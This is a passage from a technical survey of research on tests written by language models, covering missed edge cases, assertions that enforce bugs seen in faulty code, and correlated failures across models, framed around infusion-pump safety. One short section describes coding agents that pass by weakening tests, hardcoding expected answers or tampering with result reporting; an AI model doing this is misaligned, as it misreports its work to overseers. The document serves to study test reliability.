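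To measure oracle strength, Shi and colleagues count a mutant as killed when an assertion fails, but not when the test merely crashes. Suppose a function returns the latest sensor reading, and a test gets the bubble size from that reading but asserts nothing about it. If a mutant returns null instead, the test crashes. An ordinary mutation tool counts this as a kill, even though the test would pass with any bubble size, including a wrong one. Shi and colleagues also count a kill when the test handles the type of exception the original code throws but lets a different type thrown by the mutant escape, because the test has then distinguished the two.

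### Ordinary inputs and untested error handling

The functions came from a large public collection of open-source code. Shi and colleagues chose 895 that ranked in the top 5% on either of two measures of complexity, and 700 simpler ones for comparison. GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each wrote tests for every complex function under four prompting strategies, which gave 14,320 tests. (A test here is a file, which can contain several test cases.)

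Of these, 19.7% did not compile or failed when run. Another 7.5% were placeholders that one tool produced instead of tests, and 0.7% had other problems. That left 10,329 tests to score. Qwen3-Coder-30B accounted for 58.6% of the 3,991 excluded tests.

Wrong assertions accounted for 15.6% of the excluded tests, or about 4% of all tests. Shi and colleagues took the existing code as correct and counted an assertion as wrong if it disagreed with that code. If a function contained a real fault and a test asserted the right result, they would have excluded that test too. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, found that failed assertions made up 64% of the errors in tests from three older systems.

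The remaining tests scored as follows:

| Part of the test | What it should check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Negative numbers | 23.8% |
| | Null | 34.8% |
| | Empty strings and collections | 38.8% |
| | True and false | over 93% |
| Control flow | Catch blocks | 0.100 |
| | Default groups | 0.312 |
| | `if` conditions | 0.448 |
| Assertions | Exceptions | 0.625 |
| | Returned collections | 0.710 |
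| | Returned true or false | 0.899 |

A default group is the part of a multiple-choice statement that runs when no listed case applies, such as when a pump receives an unrecognized mode number.

Shi and colleagues suggest that models do well when the code or the type makes the value obvious, and badly when they have to produce an input that nothing mentions. The scores for true and false fit this explanation, but null is sometimes written in the code too. In their own example, a condition checks whether a string is null or empty, and two tests, with an empty string and an ordinary one, cover both branches without using null. They did not test the explanation by comparing functions whose code mentions null with functions whose code doesn't.

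The input scores are probably somewhat too low. The analysis recognizes only values that are easy to trace in the test's source code, and it could not determine 29.3% of the arguments. It also requires a null test for every parameter that can be null, even if the function's contract forbids null.

The catch-block score of 0.100 may understate the share of catch blocks that the tests ran. Tests may have run some blocks without detecting that they were empty, and hardly any test would detect this in a block that normally only writes to a log. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured execution directly, in code changes that AI coding agents submitted to open-source projects. The existing tests and the agents' own tests together left 81.0% of the new error-handling lines unexecuted in Python and 86.0% in Java. The Java figure is based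 on only 43 lines, but it is far higher than the 13.3% for lines with `if` statements. In Python, the tests also missed 63.1% of plain assignments, so error handling was only somewhat worse than the rest.

Assertions about returned values had an average oracle strength of 0.842. Oracle strength, like a mutation score, is calculated on the assumption that the present code is correct, so a test that asserts "motor on" for a faulty pump gets a full score. The high average is therefore compatible with the finding by Hamidi and colleagues that generated assertions missed almost all the faults that the tests triggered.

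The assertions were weaker at checking the contents of objects. When Shi and colleagues replaced an object with one of the same type that held default values, the tests detected only 53 of 163 changes. In a pump, such a change could produce a dose record that exists but contains a zero. Tests for exceptions were often too broad, accepting any exception.

Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, offer a possible reason for the weak exception tests. They studied three small models trained to predict whether a test should expect an exception. Deleting the documentation on when a function throws an exception lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. For one model, changing three or four pieces of text, often just line breaks, was typically enough to reverse a correct prediction. The largest had 7 billion parameters, so the much larger models that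 Shi and colleagues tested may not share the weakness.

Code complexity does not fully explain why the tests miss some inputs. When GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B wrote tests for the 700 simple functions, negative and empty inputs were again among the least covered. None of the simple functions had a catch block that could be scored, so the comparison does not show whether models test error handling better in simple code.

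### Planning and mutation feedback help with inputs

The simplest of the four strategies gave the model only the source code and basic information about the task. With planning, the model listed the function's purpose, inputs, branches and exceptions before writing the tests. Mutation feedback added one round after planning that showed the model which mutants its tests had failed to kill. The fourth strategy used Panta, an existing tool that looks for untested paths and repairs tests, but limited it to one repair.

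| Input and model | Source only | Planning | Planning and feedback | Panta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null, GPT-5.4 | 33% | 66% | 69% | 26% |
| Null, Gemini-3.6-flash | 31% | 62% | 66% | 32% |
| Null, Gemma-4-31B | 22% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Empty, GPT-5.4 | 49% | 40% | 55% | 32% |
| Empty, Gemini-3.6-flash | 39% | 47% | 54% | 31% |
| Empty, Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 40% |

Planning doubled the coverage of null inputs for two of the models, and feedback added little. Feedback helped more with negative numbers, raising coverage from 43% with planning alone to 62% for GPT-5.4, and from 33% to 42% for Gemini-3.6-flash. Even with planning and feedback, GPT-5.4's tests left out about a third of the null and negative inputs.

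Neither strategy improved the testing of error handling much. GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 on catch blocks with planning, 0.13 with feedback and 0.18 with Panta. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.01, 0.08 and 0.10. Planning lowered GPT-5.4's score for `if` conditions from 0.72 to 0.63.

The feedback may be part of the reason. It came from PIT, a standard mutation tool for Java, which produced mutants for only 45% of the catch blocks and 1.4% of the statements that throw exceptions. The rest had no surviving mutants to guide the model. But explicitly requesting exception conditions in the planning prompt also had little effect, so better mutants alone may not be enough. Testing a catch block often requires making another component fail, which is harder than passing `null`.

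These comparisons are approximate because each strategy's score covers only the tests that ran. Shi and colleagues excluded 32.7% of the tests written from source code alone and 21.5% of those written with planning, so the strategies were scored on somewhat different sets of functions.

### Documented behaviour that no test checks

Shi and colleagues derive what a test should check from the function's code. Their method can identify a missing null test even if the code has no null check, because the parameter's type is enough to show that the test is needed. It cannot find a requirement that nobody implemented, such as the pump's air check.

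*Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (Paul and Holmes, 2026) comes closer to the requirements by using the documentation programmers write above each function. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the documentation and the code and lists the behaviours a user would expect. It then reads the tests that run the function and marks which of those behaviours they check.

One example is a Java function that, according to its documentation, returns the same empty array every time. Its only test checks that the array is empty. This gives 100% coverage, but the test would still pass if someone changed the function to create a new array on each call.

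Paul and Holmes applied the method to ten widely used Java libraries and extracted 20,729 documented behaviours. The model flagged 5,083 as untested. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that about 71% of these were real gaps, so at least 17.5% of the behaviours had no test. The gaps commonly involved exceptions, null or empty inputs, and side effects such as changes to stored data. Five of the gaps pointed to inconsistencies in the libraries, which the developers fixed after Paul and Holmes reported them.

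Functions with more than 90% line coverage made up 92.3% of all the functions and contained 85.4% of the gaps, slightly less than their proportional share. But at least one behaviour was untested in 38.2% of the functions with perfect line coverage and in 29.6% of those with a perfect mutation score.

For four of the libraries, Paul and Holmes examined generated tests as well as these human-written ones. The generators were ASTER, which uses a language model, and EvoSuite, an older search-based tool. ASTER's tests missed 27.1% of the documented behaviours and EvoSuite's missed 20.6%. Both rates were higher than for the developers' own tests, though the tools did not cover exactly the same functions. Neither tool uses documentation to decide what to test. The estimates assume that the model's flags were as accurate for generated tests as for human-written ones, which Paul and Holmes did not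 check.

### People also favour normal inputs

Shi and colleagues had no human-written tests to compare with, so their results do not show that models are worse than people. Earlier research had established that developers test normal behaviour more than exceptional behaviour. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception. Among functions that raised an exception, the median function did so in one call out of ten. A Python calendar function that rejects invalid months received 221 calls, and only 3 used an invalid month. Three calls may be enough, because one good test can check an error. The study could not count functions whose error handling never ran.

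Some evidence also suggests that AI agents use more unusual inputs than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) searched Python test files from open-source projects for values such as null, zero and negative numbers. Null appeared in 13.4% of the agents' files and 8.3% of the human ones, and zero in 27.7% and 11.2%. However, the search program recognized assertions in about 16% of the agents' files and only 7% of the human ones, so the agents' files may simply have contained more test code that it could read. It also found no negative numbers in either group, probably because it looked for −1 as a single value, while Python's parser represents it as a minus sign applied to 1.

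The information a model is given about a fault also matters. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash descriptions of known bugs and the code changes that fixed them. Its tests caught 20 of 29 bugs, compared with 5 for existing human-written tests, and used more varied inputs. The human testers did not have this information, so the result shows that a model can target a fault when given information about it.

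### Why these gaps matter more in a pump

Unusual inputs matter more in a pump than in a charting library, where a missing null check may only leave a chart blank. In a pump, they are often the first sign of danger. A lost message can arrive as null or as an empty list, and a disconnected sensor may report zero or a negative number. The code that stops the motor to protect the patient may be in a catch block or default branch, which a suite that checks only normal operation does not test.

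Adding one well-chosen input can help a test catch many more faults. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran every repair they could assemble from fixed menus of code fragments. A check with typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs, and adding a single edge case from a release note cut that to 6.5%.

None of these studies measured hazards. A catch block that closes a file counts the same as one that stops a motor, and the code came from general open-source projects. Much embedded software is written in C, which has no exceptions, so functions report errors by returning status codes. Status codes might be easier for a model to test, because an `if` statement in the code shows what to check.

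Aircraft software at levels A to C needs statement coverage, which would reveal that no test runs the handler for a failed sensor. It often would not reveal that the tests lack a null or negative input, because an ordinary value can run the same lines. It also often would not reveal that the tests run a piece of code without checking all of its behaviour.

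## Experiments on tests written after the code

A language model that reads a program before testing it tends to treat the program's behavior as correct. If the program is faulty, the model may choose an input that triggers the fault and then write an assertion that requires the wrong result.

### One input, two opposite assertions

Zhao and colleagues give an example from Defects4J. The function `StringUtils.equals`, from a widely used Java library, should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java has several types that hold text, including `String`, which cannot change, and `StringBuilder`, which can. Two values with the same letters should count as equal even if their types differ. The faulty version, with shorter names, is:

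```
boolean equals(CharSequence a, CharSequence b) {
    if (a == b) return true;
    if (a == null || b == null) return false;
    return a.equals(b);
}
```

The fault is in the last line. When `a` is a `String`, Java's built-in comparison returns true only if `b` is a `String` too. The developers' fix uses that comparison only when both values are `String`s, and otherwise compares the characters one by one.

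Zhao and colleagues gave one model the same prompt twice, once with each version of the function. Both times it wrote a test that compares "abc" with a `StringBuilder` holding "abc":

```
from the correct code:  assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
from the faulty code:   assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The input triggers the fault in both tests, but only the first assertion detects it. In the second, the model recorded the wrong expected result, so the test passes on the faulty code and will fail only when somebody repairs the function.

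A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and all the preceding text affects which token is likely to come next. The code specifies exactly what the function does for each input, while the function's name and surroundings give only a rough indication of what it should do. Including the faulty code in the prompt therefore makes the model more likely to write `assertFalse`.

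A companion paper by the same team, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this shift. For a test *T* made of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and code *C* in the prompt, the score is the average log probability of a token:

```
S(T, C) = (1/|T|) · Σ log P(t_i | C, t_1, ..., t_(i−1))
```

Three open models scored tests that models from other developers had written. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, tests that assert the faulty behaviour had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 when the prompt contained the faulty code and −1.31 when it contained the fixed code. Tests that detect the fault were less likely with the faulty code (−1.30) than with the fixed code (−1.23). The other two scorers showed the same pattern. Over a test of 50 tokens, a difference of 0.10 per token makes the whole test about 150 times as likely.

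Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), gave a language model the opening of a test and asked it for the missing assertion. The assertions tended to capture the program's actual behaviour rather than its expected behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), compared tests that models wrote from correct and from incorrect code. In one of their comparisons, the share of GPT-4 Turbo's tests that were correct fell from 51.5% with correct code to 27.3% with incorrect code. StarCoder, a much weaker model, wrote almost no correct tests in either case (1.0% and 1.2%).

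Huang and colleagues counted every test that passes on the faulty code as misled. Zhao and colleagues object to this count because a faulty program still gives the right result on many inputs. In their data, about 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the fixed one, so those tests did not assert a faulty result.

### The same faults with and without the code in view

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many faults a model misses because it has seen the code. The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 short problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks).

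Each model wrote ten programs for every task. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's own tests. They dropped any that failed more than half of those tests, since almost any testing would expose them. From the rest, they kept the program that failed the fewest tests for each task, treating its fault as the hardest to catch.

The models then wrote tests for these programs in two settings. In the first, the request for tests continued the original conversation, which contained the task description followed by the faulty program. People usually work with coding assistants this way. In the second, the model started a new conversation with only the task description. A suite detected the fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution. The models could repair tests that did not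 compile, but did not revise tests in response to test failures.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. Some programs with undetected faults would still fail a test, but only because the test's expected result was wrong.

The tests missed three quarters of the faults even when the models could not see the code. One likely reason is that each model had misinterpreted the description when it wrote the program and could repeat the error when it wrote the tests. A different model might not make the same mistake.

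Konstantinou and colleagues also tried putting the code and the description together in a fresh prompt, and tried three prompting techniques meant to make a model more careful. With summarization, the model describes the code in words before testing it. With chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons about the expected behaviour first. With chain-of-verification, it writes the tests, answers checking questions about them and corrects them. The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each setting lost compared with the description alone.

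| Model | Description and code | Summary | Chain-of-thought | Self-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

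Every loss is statistically significant. The averages are across the five models, and the paper's summary gives figures one point lower for chain-of-thought and for the same conversation. None of the techniques made up for the effect of showing the model the code. A summary of a faulty program is likely to describe the fault as a feature, and a model that reasons from the faulty code can reason soundly and still reach the wrong expected result.

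Adding the code to the description lowered scores by 13.2 points on average. Then removing the description lowered them by only another 1.9 points, which is not a significant difference. The description apparently had little effect once the models were given the code. A team that includes both the requirements and the implementation in the prompt therefore shouldn't assume that the tests will follow the requirements.

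The loss in fault detection doesn't show up in line coverage. The tests executed between 95.7% and 99.2% of the lines when the models saw only the description, and between 95.3% and 98.9% when they also saw the code. The number of tests doesn't explain the loss either. With self-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults. The tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults of any setting while detecting the most. This suggests that the assertions are the cause, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine them directly.

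Real requirements are often vaguer than benchmark descriptions, so the researchers repeated the MBPP experiment with descriptions that others had deliberately weakened. Tests written from these descriptions still beat tests written from the full description plus the code, by 14.0 points when the weakened description left information out, 11.6 when it used vaguer words and 10.6 when it changed the formatting. For some models, tests from the weakened descriptions even beat tests from the full description alone.

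This result probably doesn't carry over to an incomplete specification for an infusion pump. MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, and a model can infer what a function that sorts a list should do. It might also have learned that infusion pumps must stop when there is air in the line, but it cannot infer that the maximum rate for a particular drug is 250 millilitres an hour if the requirement leaves the number out.

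### Why a related study detected only 1% to 2%

Hamidi and colleagues found that generated tests detected just 1% to 2% of faults. Konstantinou and Papadakis worked on both studies, which used the same five models, and the three benchmarks here are among the four that Hamidi and colleagues used. The studies differ in three ways that could each lower the rate.

Hamidi and colleagues chose harder faults. They kept a faulty program only if at most a quarter of the tests triggered its fault, while Konstantinou and colleagues allowed up to half. Hamidi's group also measured difficulty with a larger set of tests, including some that a model wrote to find small differences between a program and the reference solution. The extra tests revealed subtler faults, and the group kept the hardest one for each task.

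Hamidi and colleagues also used smaller suites. They picked tests from a pool only until the suite matched the pool's coverage or mutation score, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues ran every test the model had written. Hamidi and colleagues report detection rates of 2.7% to 8.0%, depending on the benchmark, for what appears to be the whole pool.

The third difference is how the models repaired their tests. Both studies used the same simple tool, which returns errors to the model for correction. Hamidi and colleagues left it in its default configuration, but Konstantinou and colleagues restricted it to compilation errors. If the default configuration also returns test failures, the model can change a correct assertion to match the faulty program.

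Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Neither the 14% nor the 1% to 2% is therefore a general detection rate for generated tests. The difference between 14% and 25% is better evidence, because it comes from the same models and the same faulty programs. Choosing hard faults could change the size of that difference but could not create it. The studies agree that assertions are the weak point, but they share authors, models and benchmarks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

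### Real faults and stronger models

Zhao and colleagues in Toronto provide independent evidence. Their companion paper used the same 318 faulty Java methods and 11 models as their study of coverage. Programmers really made these faults, and nobody selected them for difficulty.

A model given the faulty code wrote an average of 138 tests that asserted the faulty behaviour was correct and 104 that detected the fault, out of about 3,500. When given the fixed code, it wrote 16 that asserted the faulty behaviour and 304 that detected the fault. Working from the faulty code cut the number of tests that detected the fault by two thirds. Developers looking for a fault do not have the fixed code, so this comparison measures the harm done by faulty code, not an improvement that a team could obtain.

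In a more practical comparison, the researchers had each model write a short description of what the function was meant to do, then write tests from that description without the code. They also tried giving the model only the context, such as the function's name, its parameters and the rest of the class.

| What the model saw | Methods whose fault the tests detected, of 318 | Methods with a test that asserted the fault |
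|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code and description | 52 | 61 |
| Description only | 73 | 48 |
| Surroundings only | 55 | 29 |

The tests detected the faults in 14% of the methods when the model was given the code and 23% when it was given only the description. These figures are close to the 14% and 25% of Konstantinou and colleagues. The closeness is partly luck, since the languages, faults and models differ, but the difference is in the same direction. In the last row, models given less information about the function found more of the faults but also wrote many more useless tests. Only 57% of the tests in that setting passed on either version of the code, compared with 81% for the description.

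Telling the models to look for mistakes in the code first and then test the corrected behaviour, with the code still in view, helped only a little. The number of methods with a detected fault rose from 45 to 54, but the number with a test that asserted the faulty behaviour as correct also rose, from 62 to 66. Letting the models revise their tests had a similar effect. Over three rounds, the tests written from the faulty code gained an average of 18 that detected a fault and 32 that asserted one.

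The models in all these experiments are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, but the results don't suggest that a stronger model would be better at recognizing the fault. Among the 11 models, those that wrote the most fault-detecting tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-asserting tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. A model that follows code accurately can work out what a faulty program returns, and so can write a test that expects that result. OpenAI's o4-mini is an extreme case. It wrote 248 tests that detected the fault when it saw the fixed code, but only 36 when it saw the faulty code, along with 130 that asserted the fault.

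That trend may not continue. A model strong enough to notice that `a.equals(b)` fails for mixed types could report the mistake instead of writing a test that expects it, and newer models are much better at finding faults in code. But even a capable model could not recognize some faults without the requirement, such as a pump limit of 2500 that should be 250.

### Whole repositories and later repairs

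Benchmark tasks are small, and a model working on a large project sees much more context. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses 145 real changes that developers had merged into three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). Papadakis also co-wrote the two related studies above.

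The researchers put small artificial faults into the functions that each change touched. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model that saw both versions could write a test to catch it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and had up to six attempts to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed. The researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last attempt, which ordinary tools would discard.

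They sorted the tests by running each one on the faulty and the correct code:

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Charoosaei and colleagues call the tests in the first row fault-enforcing. These tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as the fault-revealing tests in the second row. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

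These percentages are shares of tests, so they are not comparable with the 14% and 25% of Konstantinou and colleagues, which are shares of faulty programs. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from seeing the code, because the model never worked from a description alone. The model also kept revising its tests until they passed on the faulty code, which favours fault-enforcing tests. Many existing tools revise tests in the same way, so the figures are still informative about those tools. But the researchers think their rate of fault-revealing tests is probably too high, because artificial faults can be unrealistically obvious.

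Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests, and the fault each one enforced, through later changes to the projects. At the end of the recorded history, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Developers' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

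Such a test can do more harm than having no test. Suppose a model wrote a test for the pump code that lacks the air check, and the test asserts that the motor runs with air in the line. Years later an engineer adds the check, and the test fails. The engineer must decide whether the repair or the test is wrong, and a long-standing test suggests that somebody once intended the old behaviour. If the engineer trusts the test and undoes the repair, the pump will again run with air in the line.

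### Agents that make the tests pass without doing the task

In the experiments above, models wrote wrong tests because the code misled them. An AI agent that can edit files and run commands can also get a passing result without solving its task. It may weaken or change a test, write code that returns only the answers the tests look for, or interfere with the program that reports the results. Even if the tests are stored where the agent cannot edit them, an agent that can read them can still pass by writing code that returns only the expected answers.

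## Does a different model give an independent check?

If a language model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it writes tests, a team can have a second model write the tests. The second model's tests will expose a mistake only if that model does not make the same one. Engineers faced this problem with human programmers decades ago, when some proposed running several separately written programs at once in critical systems.

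### Separate programmers made the same mistakes

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same requirements. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, meaning they coincide no more often than chance predicts, two or more programs fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The benefit of N-version programming depends on this independence.

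Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification, and did not let them discuss the task with each other. The program examines radar points and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

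The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If *p_i* is the failure rate of program *i* and failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is:

```
P_more = 1 − P_0 − P_1
P_0    = Π (1 − p_i)                     no program fails
P_1    = Σ p_i · Π_(j≠i) (1 − p_j)       exactly one program fails
```

If the programs failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed would produce about 126 shared failures in a million inputs. They counted 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess is 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

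About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. The specification required programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which other researchers had already used and which had been corrected. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so common teaching does not explain them.

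Two programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers think differently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails only on a random tenth of those. Each then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. These shared failures are as dangerous to a patient on a pump as those caused by a shared misunderstanding.

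Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was limited to one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they said that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though not by as much as the theory predicted.

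They also described a proposal close to what teams now do with language models. Working out the correct result for thousands of test inputs takes a lot of work, so some engineers wanted to write a second program to serve as the test oracle and accept every result that matched. If both programs contain the same fault, they produce the same wrong result and the test passes.

### The same experiment with coding agents

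Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent tools with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each combination for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million new inputs.

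The other programs often failed on the same inputs. At least two failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was again geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the triangle is long and flat.

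Programs written with different companies' tools still often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Among pairs from different tools, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) among pairs from the same tool.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and voting groups of three failed on an average of 131. But one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting is good at overriding a program that is wrong alone, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

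### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification could be unusual, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models solved each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-v3.2, GPT-OSS 120B and several small models, but none of the largest available. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, much as a team would reject a program that obviously doesn't work.

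They then compared the remaining programs in pairs. Suppose that a problem has *T* tests, that program *i* fails *F_i* of them and program *j* fails *F_j*, and that both fail *O_ij* of the same tests. If failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures *E_ij*, its variance and the resulting score are:

```
E_ij   = F_i · F_j / T
Var_ij = F_i · F_j · (T − F_i) · (T − F_j) / (T² · (T − 1))
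Z_ij   = (O_ij − E_ij) / √Var_ij
```

*Z* is the number of standard deviations by which the shared failures exceed the number expected by chance. Suppose two programs run the same 30 tests. One fails 6, the other fails 5, and 4 of those failures are shared. The expected number of shared failures is 6 × 5 / 30 = 1.0. The variance is 6 × 5 × 24 × 25 / (900 × 29), or 0.69, so *Z* is 3 / 0.83, or about 3.6. An overlap of four or more would happen by chance about once in 390 times. Because the formula accounts for how many tests each program fails, two programs do not get a high score merely because both fail often.

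The average *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases.

Part of the rise in average *Z* from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases comes from having more tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests have a *Z* of √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, so the highest possible score grows with *T*. This maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 edge cases. The two averages are roughly 68% and 77% of their maximums, so failures still overlap more on edge cases.

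Nogueira and colleagues also simulated voting. The average reliability, meaning the probability that a program or group passes every test for a problem, was 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for groups of five. To see how much shared failures cost, they divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have given:

```
effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)
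```

For groups of five the result was 0.44. Independence would therefore have raised reliability to about 0.95 instead of 0.91. The effectiveness depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

| What the five programs had in common | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

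Asking one model five times captured about a quarter of the possible gain. Mixing models nearly doubled that share, while rewording the prompt made little difference. The gain also depended on which models were mixed. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with an average *Z* of 0.80, and groups of five drawn from those two reached an effectiveness of 0.69. Combining some pairs of weak models produced almost no gain.

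No mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and its strongest combination with another model had 0.97. (The absolute figures deserve less weight than the comparisons, because the study's own counts imply that only about 68% of the programs that survived the basic tests were fully correct.)

Even programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same mistake. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared one mistake. They used only totals, such as the grid's dimensions, when the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. A team that measured only which tests failed would have overestimated how much these programs differed.

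### What shared failures mean for tests

Nogueira and colleagues measured programs, not tests, but their results matter for tests too. A test's expected result is what its author thinks a correct program would return, and working that out takes much the same understanding as writing the program. If two models would both program a rule wrongly, the second is likely to write a test that expects the first one's wrong answer.

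But a test has an advantage over a vote, which gives the right answer only if most of the programs are right. A test alerts the team whenever the program's output differs from the expected result. In the worked example, the first program fails 6 tests and the second shares 4 of those failures. If the second program supplied the expected results, the tests would still expose the other 2 failures, compared with an average of 5 if the two programs failed independently. They would also raise one false alarm, on the input where only the second program is wrong. According to Knight and Leveson, Airbus used two programs in this way on the A310 airliner. If the programs controlling its slats and flaps disagreed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely.

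Two programs that fail the same test may return different wrong answers, and comparing them would then reveal the failure. The overlap that Nogueira and colleagues measured can therefore overstate how often a comparison would miss a failure in functions that return a number, such as a dose. It doesn't overstate this for functions that return yes or no, because two wrong answers are then always the same. For example, a function might decide whether a pump's motor may run. If the programs from both models treat a silent air sensor as meaning there is no air, both will allow the motor to run.

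The voting experiments also supplied the inputs, whereas a test writer has to choose them. A model that omits the case of a sensor that stops sending data when writing the program may also omit it from the tests. The high overlap on edge cases makes this a reasonable worry, but those experiments did not measure it.

### Models pass their own tests too easily

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked at inputs and expected results separately. It used 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and four models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B. Each model solved the problems and wrote tests for them. The researchers then compared how often each model's programs passed that model's own tests with how often they passed the official ones.

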